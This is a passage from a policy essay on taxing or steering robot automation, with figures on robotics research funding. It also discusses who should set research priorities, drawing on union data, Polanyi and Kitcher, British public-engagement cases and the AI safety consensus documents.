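The best evidence that this might help comes from Dauth and colleagues, who split the German regions by union membership. In the more unionised half, the effect of robots on keeping workers at their original plant was twice as large as in the other half, and the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. Existing workers don't appear to have kept their jobs at the expense of newcomers, because young people also lost fewer manufacturing opportunities in the more unionised regions.

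However, these regions may differ in other ways that matter, such as their industries or local politics, and the estimates for each half are imprecise. Union membership is also only a rough indicator of how strong works councils are. The results are still encouraging because they suggest that the same kind of robot can have different effects depending on who takes part in the decision. Consultation also spares governments from having to predict those effects. It does less for temporary staff and contractors, or for people whose employer closes after losing business to an automated rival.

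### Telling replacement from assistance

Gates's critics object that officials can't tell which machines replace people. Infobae's *Bill Gates propone una medida ante el avance de los robots* (2026) notes that replacement is even harder to identify with AI tools, which may take over part of many jobs without eliminating any of them. It reports that the International Federation of Robotics, which represents robot makers, opposes a tax on robots and would prefer a tax on the profits from automation.

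The care-home sling shows that the objection is largely right about judgements made in advance. This is a serious problem for a tax on selected robots, but a much smaller one for lower payroll taxes or less generous write-offs, which apply regardless of what a machine does. Research funders can tolerate more mistakes than tax offices can. If a funder backs ten promising aids and three turn out to replace people, the other seven may still be worth having, but a company taxed by mistake will go to court.

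Governments could instead wait and see. CNews's *Российский профсоюз просит ввести «налог на роботов»* (2026) reports that a Russian union of platform workers has proposed helping staff at companies where the number of robots rises while the number of employees falls. The money would come from charges on jobs that robots replaced and a tax on excess profits from automation.

This test is easy to apply but would miss many of the people affected. A growing company could buy robots instead of hiring and never reduce its staff. Another could move its robots into a separate subsidiary. And if Russian factories behaved like German ones, much of the loss would fall on young people the factories never hired, while the payments went to existing staff. A broader fund for jobseekers in the affected regions would reach more of the people affected.

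### Factories abroad and ageing workforces

If one country taxes robots, manufacturers may build their next factory in another. A small tax would rarely justify a move by itself. If robots account for 5% of a factory's costs and the tax makes them 10% more expensive, total costs rise by only 0.5%. But some manufacturers compete on margins that thin, and they may need robots to stay in a high-wage country. The German results are a reason for caution, because a tax that drove away a car plant would also eliminate the service jobs that depend on it.

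Acemoglu and colleagues find that even a government that can't tax capital heavily, because investors would leave, should want less automation than the market produces. But this doesn't show that a factory would stay if the government taxed its robots. The risk of businesses moving away is smaller for work that has to happen near the customer, such as cleaning, care and local deliveries. Many makers of general-purpose robots hope to sell to businesses that do this work, so a tax limited to those businesses would have less effect on trade. It would also raise the price of care, which many families already struggle to afford.

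Ageing countries may instead face a shortage of workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the faster spread of robots in several European countries largely to faster ageing. The Russian union also wants to subsidise industrial robots until 2030 to relieve labour shortages, and to start taxing them only after that. Russia had 40 robots per 10,000 workers in 2025 and aims for 145 by 2030.

A labour shortage raises wages. If the worker in the earlier example cost $23 before tax instead of $20, the $21 robot would be cheaper even without taxes, and using it would waste nothing. The robot would still be cheaper with a 10.15% automation tax, at about $24.29 after tax compared with $28.75 for the worker. So the need for robots in ageing societies is a strong argument against heavy taxes and bans, but a weak one for keeping a tax advantage that also applies where workers are plentiful.

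### Paying people instead

The remaining alternative is to let firms use the most productive robots and share the proceeds with workers. This is the better policy if sharing costs little. Suppose one robot design would earn its owners $100 million and cost workers $40 million, while another would earn the owners $20 million and the workers $30 million. With the first design, the government could take $70 million from the owners and give it to the workers. Both groups would then be $30 million better off, so the workers would do as well as under the second design and the owners would do $10 million better.

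That stops being true if more than an eighth of the money is lost, for example to administration or because taxes discourage useful activity. To deliver $70 million, the government would then have to take more than $80 million, leaving the owners with less than they would earn from the second design. But if the first design earned its owners $200 million, the government could lose about 60% of the money it took and still do as well as the second design. Steering therefore makes the most sense for so-so automation, where it would sacrifice little output, and the least sense for robots that make a country much richer.

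Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that voters and politicians would keep up very large payments. They add that jobs give people identity, pride and meaning, which the payments don't replace. Gates makes a similar point about the value of work. The argument about meaning is more convincing for a skilled trade than for unloading hot trucks at night. A good policy would let robots take the jobs that people are glad to lose.

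In the 2026 version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz argue that as technology reduces the value of labour, steering becomes more valuable up to a point, after which its value falls and redistribution should take over. Steering would then focus more on human well-being than on worker productivity.

A $24,000 humanoid that lasted three years and worked 4,000 hours a year would cost $2 an hour, plus electricity and repairs. Current humanoids can't do most people's jobs. If later ones could do them at that price, a tax would have to raise the robots' hourly cost to more than seven times as much to keep a worker on $15 an hour competitive. Giving people money would then be far cheaper than holding the robots back, as long as the government could still tax the robots' owners.

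## Who should set research priorities?

For a government to steer robotics toward tools that help workers, somebody has to decide which research to fund, but nobody makes that decision for robotics as a whole. Civilian agencies, armed forces, companies and investors each fund what serves their own purposes. The public can influence the civilian agencies most easily, but those agencies have by far the least money.

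### Who pays now

The International Federation of Robotics (2025) compared official research programmes in 13 countries. IEEE RAS's *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World Spotlight of the Month* covers the Pentagon's 2026 budget request, and Task & Purpose covers the 2027 request. F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026) and PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* give figures for private investment.

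| Funder | Amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | About $70 million requested | 2024 | Civilian robotics research |
| European Commission | $183.5 million | 2023–25 | Robotics work programme |
| South Korea | $128 million | 2024–28 | Research and support for industry |
| China, intelligent-robot programme | About $45 million | Updated in 2024 | Research |
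| Pentagon | $10.3 billion | 2023 | Autonomy and robotics |
| Pentagon | $13.4 billion requested | 2026 | Autonomous systems |
| Pentagon | $53.6 billion requested | 2027 | All uncrewed systems, including buying and operating them |
| Investors, by F-Prime's count | $20.4 billion | 2025 | Companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel |
| Investors, by PitchBook's count | $27.6 billion | 2025 | 1,009 deals with start-ups |

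These figures can't be added together, and even ranking them is risky, because the NSF's money goes to research, whereas the Pentagon's 2027 request would also pay for drones, spare parts and training. The request is for a group that received only $225.9 million the year before, but part of the increase probably comes from putting existing programmes under one office. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a slightly different figure for the group, $54.6 billion.

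Congress may approve far less than the request. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations*, the drone money depends on a separate budget bill, an approach that House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for the group. The House committee's figure for the group is $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*.

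The Asian figures are also flawed. The International Federation of Robotics values Japan's Moonshot programme at both $440 million and 25 billion yen, but 25 billion yen was worth only about $170 million in 2025. The programme also has ten goals, many of them unrelated to robots, and runs until 2050. China's research programme is far smaller than the state's 60-billion-yuan AI fund, although that fund invests in the whole AI industry. Research budgets therefore understate how much the Chinese state influences robotics. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the five-year plan for 2026–2030 aims to turn China's AI research towards physical uses, with robots as the main driver.

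Like PAISI's total, the investors' figures include money for factories and exclude what large companies spend from their own revenue. But the gap between private and civilian public funding is too wide to be explained by what the figures include or omit. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* reports that venture capital funds put $9.9 billion into robotics start-ups in the third quarter of 2026, up from $4.3 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. If the start-ups spend only a tenth of that on research, they will still spend 14 times what the NSF requested for a whole year. F-Prime found that investment tripled in general-purpose robotics and doubled in defence robotics, so private investors now favour these paths.

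### Scientists, citizens, governments or markets

Suppose a public funder has $20 million for research on elder care. It could support either a robot that looks after residents by itself or better tools for human carers, such as lighter hoists and sensors that show who needs help. Philosophers and economists have given several answers to the question of who should choose.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wanted to leave research priorities to scientists. In his 1962 essay *The Republic of Science*, he compared them to people working on a giant jigsaw puzzle. They finish fastest if they watch one another and each add whatever piece they can, because a central planner would slow them down to the planner's own pace. Scientists judge one another's work by its plausibility, importance and originality. Each specialist understands the neighbouring fields well enough to help maintain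 their standards, so nobody needs to understand all of science. Polanyi also thought practical benefits were too unpredictable to plan for. In January 1945, six months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme what use Einstein's theory of relativity might have, and neither could think of any.

Reviewers who follow Polanyi's criteria would probably prefer the autonomous robot to the hoist, because it raises newer and harder problems. Those aren't always the problems that matter to users. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) compare two systems for locating a vehicle. One is right 99% of the time but can't detect its errors. The other is right 90% of the time but detects 99% of its errors, so it gives an undetected wrong position about 0.1% of the time, a tenth as often as the first. They think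 the first is much more likely to be published in a leading journal. They also note that warehouse staff typically prefer robots that follow fixed paths and stop for obstacles, even when the robots can plan their own routes.

Polanyi was defending academic science, where his case is stronger. A laboratory that studies how skin deforms under pressure might improve both the robot and the hoist, and nobody could predict which would benefit more. His argument is much less useful to a funder choosing between two products.

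The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed in 2001 that science is "well ordered" if its priorities match those that an ideal group of citizens would choose. The group would represent the whole range of views in society. Its members would learn from experts what each line of research might achieve, then hear what other members need and adjust their own wishes. Experts would estimate the chances of success, and the group would agree on a list of priorities, or vote if it couldn't agree. Kitcher distinguished this from an ordinary poll, which would record people's wishes before they had learned from experts or each other.

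The group deciding how to spend the $20 million would include residents, relatives, night staff and taxpayers. A resident might rather be washed by a machine than by a stranger but want a person's company at meals. A carer might say that colleagues quit because of the lifting. The group could then divide the money by task instead of choosing between robots and people, an option that engineers and investors had little reason to suggest.

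Nobody can observe an ideal group, so anyone can claim that it would agree with them. Real panels are small, and if organisers pick 20 people at random, there is a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. To be sure of including carers and residents, organisers would have to invite them deliberately.

Medicine has come closest to trying this. Since 2004 Britain's James Lind Alliance has brought patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared these priorities with registered clinical trials. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians wanted researchers to study, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial ones. This is good evidence that both non-commercial and commercial research can differ from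 what patients and clinicians want, and there is no obvious reason why research on care robots would be different.

Elected governments have a better claim to speak for the public than any panel, and they can raise money. But people vote on many issues at once, and priorities can change with each budget. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that the president asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF for 2026, Congress provided $8.75 billion, and the president then asked for about $4 billion for 2027. This uncertainty makes it hard to plan a five-year project. The NSF presents the main themes of its 2027 request as supporting the administration's priorities.

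Japan's government has mostly chosen robots as its approach to elder care. The anthropologist James Wright, who spent months in a Japanese care home, reports that the state had spent more than $300 million on developing care robots by 2018. Yet in a 2019 survey of over 9,000 care institutions, only about a tenth had introduced one. Staff at the home Wright studied gave up on a lifting robot within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Later research by the economist Karen Eggleston and colleagues, however, found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts, and kept staff more easily. The robots were evidently useful to some homes, but the government had funded many that carers did not want.

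A market would have revealed that sooner, because a care home soon stops paying for a machine that sits in a cupboard. But the home's manager buys the machine, and a resident with no money has little influence. Companies also neglect improvements that rivals can easily copy, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962. For example, a better way to position a sling could prevent thousands of back injuries without earning its inventor much.

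A sensible funder would combine these answers. The government could set the total budget and rule out some purposes, such as weapons. A panel that includes carers and residents, something robotics mostly lacks, could choose the problems. Scientists could judge which proposals might solve them, and companies could compete to sell the results.

### Who was in the room

Several groups have tried to write priorities or principles for the whole field. In September 2010, about 25 people met in England's New Forest at the invitation of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities. *Can robots be Three Laws safe?* (Winfield, 2010) describes a core of robotics and AI researchers joined by academics from fields including law, psychology, philosophy and art history. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and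 colleagues, 2016) lists 14 authors for the resulting document. Twelve worked at universities or research institutes, one worked at a robotics company, and the other, Vivienne Parry, chaired the meeting. None represented care workers, factory workers or consumers.

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the funder was worried about public opinion. She heard that the British might reject robots as they had rejected genetically modified food, and that this would threaten the economy. Officials wanted the media to pay more attention to how safe robots were. Nobody had asked the academics for a document, but they wrote the principles to have something to show for their time.

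They wrote five principles, addressed to people rather than robots. Designers should not build robots as weapons, except for national security. Humans are responsible for what robots do. Robots should be as safe and secure as other products, and they should not deceive vulnerable users. People should be able to find out who is responsible for each robot. Bryson writes that most of those present wanted to rule out killing altogether, but armies already used robots, and the group decided that a principle everyone knew to be false would persuade nobody. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let owners build "self-defence" into their robots.

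The British Standards Institution included the principles in BS 8611, its 2016 guide to robot ethics, so they reached designers, but only as voluntary guidance. Bryson wanted them to become law but had found no way to achieve this. The principles also give little guidance on which robots deserve research money.

The 2015 open letter on AI came with research funding. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called for research on making AI reliable and useful to society, and nearly 7,000 people had signed it by the time a journal printed it. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, then invited proposals. Projects had to focus on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" instead of more capable, according to Communications of the ACM. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*,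 reports that 37 teams were to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the charity Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* mentions projects on AI that explains its decisions and on keeping AI-driven weapons under human control.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the grant recipients had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or joined 87 workshops. Partly because of the letter, an NSF official contacted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a later NSF call for proposals included language that he had argued for. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried about researchers relabelling work they would have done anyway as safety work. Many of the projects received only about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one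 graduate student to cost. Changing what the NSF, a large public agency, asks for may have mattered more than the grants.

In April 2025 Singapore gathered more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on research priorities for AI safety. The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Its drafters combined existing agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and revised the text over several rounds of comments. A second meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose contributors work for American and Chinese AI companies, government institutes, universities and charities. None of the employers they list mainly makes robots.

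Getting Chinese and American companies to agree on anything about safety is an achievement. They could agree partly because, as the 2026 text explains, sharing priorities gives up little or no competitive advantage. A method that looks for such agreement will leave out harder questions, such as whether to build a certain kind of robot at all. The new edition made one substantial change by adding society's ability to withstand failures and misuse as a fourth research area. There is no public evidence yet that either edition has redirected much funding. The 2026 text also acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, so better research topics won't help much if nobody has to apply the results.

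Araiza-Illan and colleagues wrote their road map after a week-long seminar in Germany in September 2023. Of the 31 authors, 29 work at universities or research institutes and two at companies, one of them the robot maker PAL Robotics. They admit that they mostly represent rich Western countries and that they do not cover the law. They list 12 urgent gaps, from ways to measure progress in responsible robotics to a second-hand market for robots, and suggest who should fill each one. They name researchers for half of the gaps and citizens for three, where citizens always appear in brackets after the experts. The road map came out only in late 2025, so it is too early to expect results.

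China's committee on humanoid standards, where the founders of Unitree and AgiBot are vice-chairs, has more power than any of these groups. According to Global Times, AgiBot's Peng Zhihui told the committee's February 2026 meeting that touch is essential to almost 80% of the factory operations that people do well and conventional automation does badly. He attributed the problem to the lack of a standard design for touch sensors. He may well be right, because a robot maker is in a good position to know. But he was also describing what his own company needs, and the committee can turn such needs into standards that guide research across the country. It plans to write these standards with government bodies, companies, research institutes and universities, but the plan does not mention the workers and households who will live with the robots.

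In the United States, the Computing Community Consortium (2024) also published a national robotics roadmap, based on contributions from researchers and industry leaders. In all these groups, most members were experts or company representatives. Only the documents backed by a standards body or a funder's money had clear effects.

### Responsible research and innovation

Responsible research and innovation tries to bring other people in while a project can still change. The EPSRC adopted a version in 2013, based largely on work by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. It has four steps. For a robot that watches over care-home residents at night, a team might take them as follows:

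1. **Anticipate.** The team describes what could happen if the robot works well, as well as if it fails. The home might cut its night staff, and a lonely resident might lose the only conversation of the evening.
2. **Reflect.** The researchers question their own reasons. They may have made the robot autonomous because residents need that, or because autonomy is easier to publish.
3. **Engage.** They put the plan and some alternatives to residents, relatives and carers before settling the design.
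4. **Act.** They change the design, the research question or the timetable in response, and the funder checks that they have done so before releasing more money.

The last step is the easiest to skip, since a team can hold workshops and then build what it had already planned. Two British cases show what can happen when a funder takes this step seriously.

In 2008 the EPSRC was preparing to fund healthcare research in nanotechnology, which uses structures a few billionths of a metre across. Before writing its call for proposals, it paid for discussions with small groups of the public in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. The groups met more than once, so people had time to learn and think about the options. They discussed several possible uses, including early diagnosis, targeted drug delivery, and "theranostic" devices that would diagnose an illness inside the body and treat it automatically.

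The participants liked technologies that would help people prevent illness or manage their own health. They were wary of theranostic devices, because a machine would make decisions they wanted left to patients and doctors. The council took this into account and gave such devices a lower priority in its call. Nobody can be sure how the call would have looked without the public's advice, and some scientists also had doubts about theranostics. But the advice came before the council had committed its money, and it concerned a choice the council was actually making.

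The other case began in 2010, when the EPSRC and two other British research councils funded SPICE, a £1.6 million project on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Most of the work was computer modelling and laboratory tests. The researchers also wanted to fly a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose. They wanted to learn how a much longer hose would behave, and the water could not have affected the climate.

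The council made the flight conditional on a review by an independent panel that included both social and natural scientists. The team had to show that the test was safe and legal, that they had explained its purpose clearly, that they had considered how others might use the results, and that they had a way to find out what the public thought. In June 2011 the panel was satisfied that the test was safe and legal but wanted more work on the other three points. In September the council postponed the flight. More than 50 organisations called for it to be cancelled, fearing that even a harmless test would encourage the development of a dangerous technology.

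About a year into the project, most of the team learned that two people connected with it had applied for a patent on similar equipment. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the flight, citing the patent and the lack of rules for such experiments. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

SPICE is often presented as proof that responsible innovation works, which is partly true. The review stopped the team from treating a controversial experiment as a routine safety matter, and the delay left time for a conflict of interest to come out. But the review did not itself cancel the flight, and it came after the council had funded the project. A discussion in 2010 might have led to a better project or saved the cost of preparing the balloon. For a robot maker, the equivalent would be consulting people before choosing the machine's job, because most of the money has been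 spent by the final safety test.

### The objections

People can judge some research priorities without technical knowledge, although scientists often object that the public doesn't know enough to set them. The nanotechnology groups could not have judged whether a particle would reach a tumour, but they could judge how much control they wanted over their own treatment, and a chemist has no special authority on that question. The more serious problem is that whoever briefs the participants can influence the result. If a robot maker supplies the film that residents watch, they will see the robot working well. A fair briefing would include its failures and the best alternative without a robot.

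Industry can also capture the process more directly. FedScoop's *House lawmakers lay groundwork to create robotics commission* reports on a bill for an 18-member commission that would recommend ways to keep America's technological lead. Soon after the bill was introduced, industry executives and members of Congress launched a partnership to influence federal robotics policy. A private commission with two senators among its co-chairs is already working. Special Competitive Studies Project's *SCSP Announces Launch of National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing* (2026) lists commissioners from the chip maker Nvidia, the robot makers FANUC and Boston Dynamics, and the investment firm a16z, along with several academics. One of the commission's aims is to set targets for how many robots industry should use, and such a group is unlikely to conclude that a factory would do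 better with fewer.

Donors can have similar influence. Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the money for the 2015 grants, and its adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. The charity thinks the ten would probably have been dropped without him. His judgement may have been excellent, but applicants could not challenge it. Agencies could limit both kinds of capture by publishing members' interests and reserving seats for people who have nothing to sell, such as care workers. Agencies would have to pay these members for their time, since they would not have a company paying them to attend.

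Many consultations change nothing. The European Union made responsible research and innovation a theme of its 2014–2020 research programme, Horizon 2020. In a 2020 article in *Science*, Peter Novitzky and colleagues found that the programme had largely failed to build these principles into the research, and the next programme gave them less prominence. The British cases suggest that before a consultation starts, the funder should name a decision that is still open and promise to publish how the answers affected it. A funder that can't name one would do better to spend the money on research.

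The hardest objection to answer is that research may simply move elsewhere. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico without asking the Mexican government. Its experiment was much closer to real climate engineering than SPICE's water-filled hose, and no panel reviewed it. British public money for outdoor experiments, however, did not return until 2025, when the research agency ARIA announced a programme of about £57 million. ARIA requires teams to publish environmental assessments and consult local people before any outdoor test. The SPICE dispute helped make such conditions seem normal.

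Most robotics research is already outside the control of civilian funders, so little of it would need to move to escape their decisions. A public agency that refuses $2 million to a humanoid project withholds a sum equal to about 0.02% of what venture capital funds invested in robotics start-ups in one quarter of 2026. The same $2 million could support several years of work on hoists, slings or robots that detect their own mistakes, which few investors want to pay for. Public funders can therefore do more by funding neglected designs than by refusing to fund popular ones.
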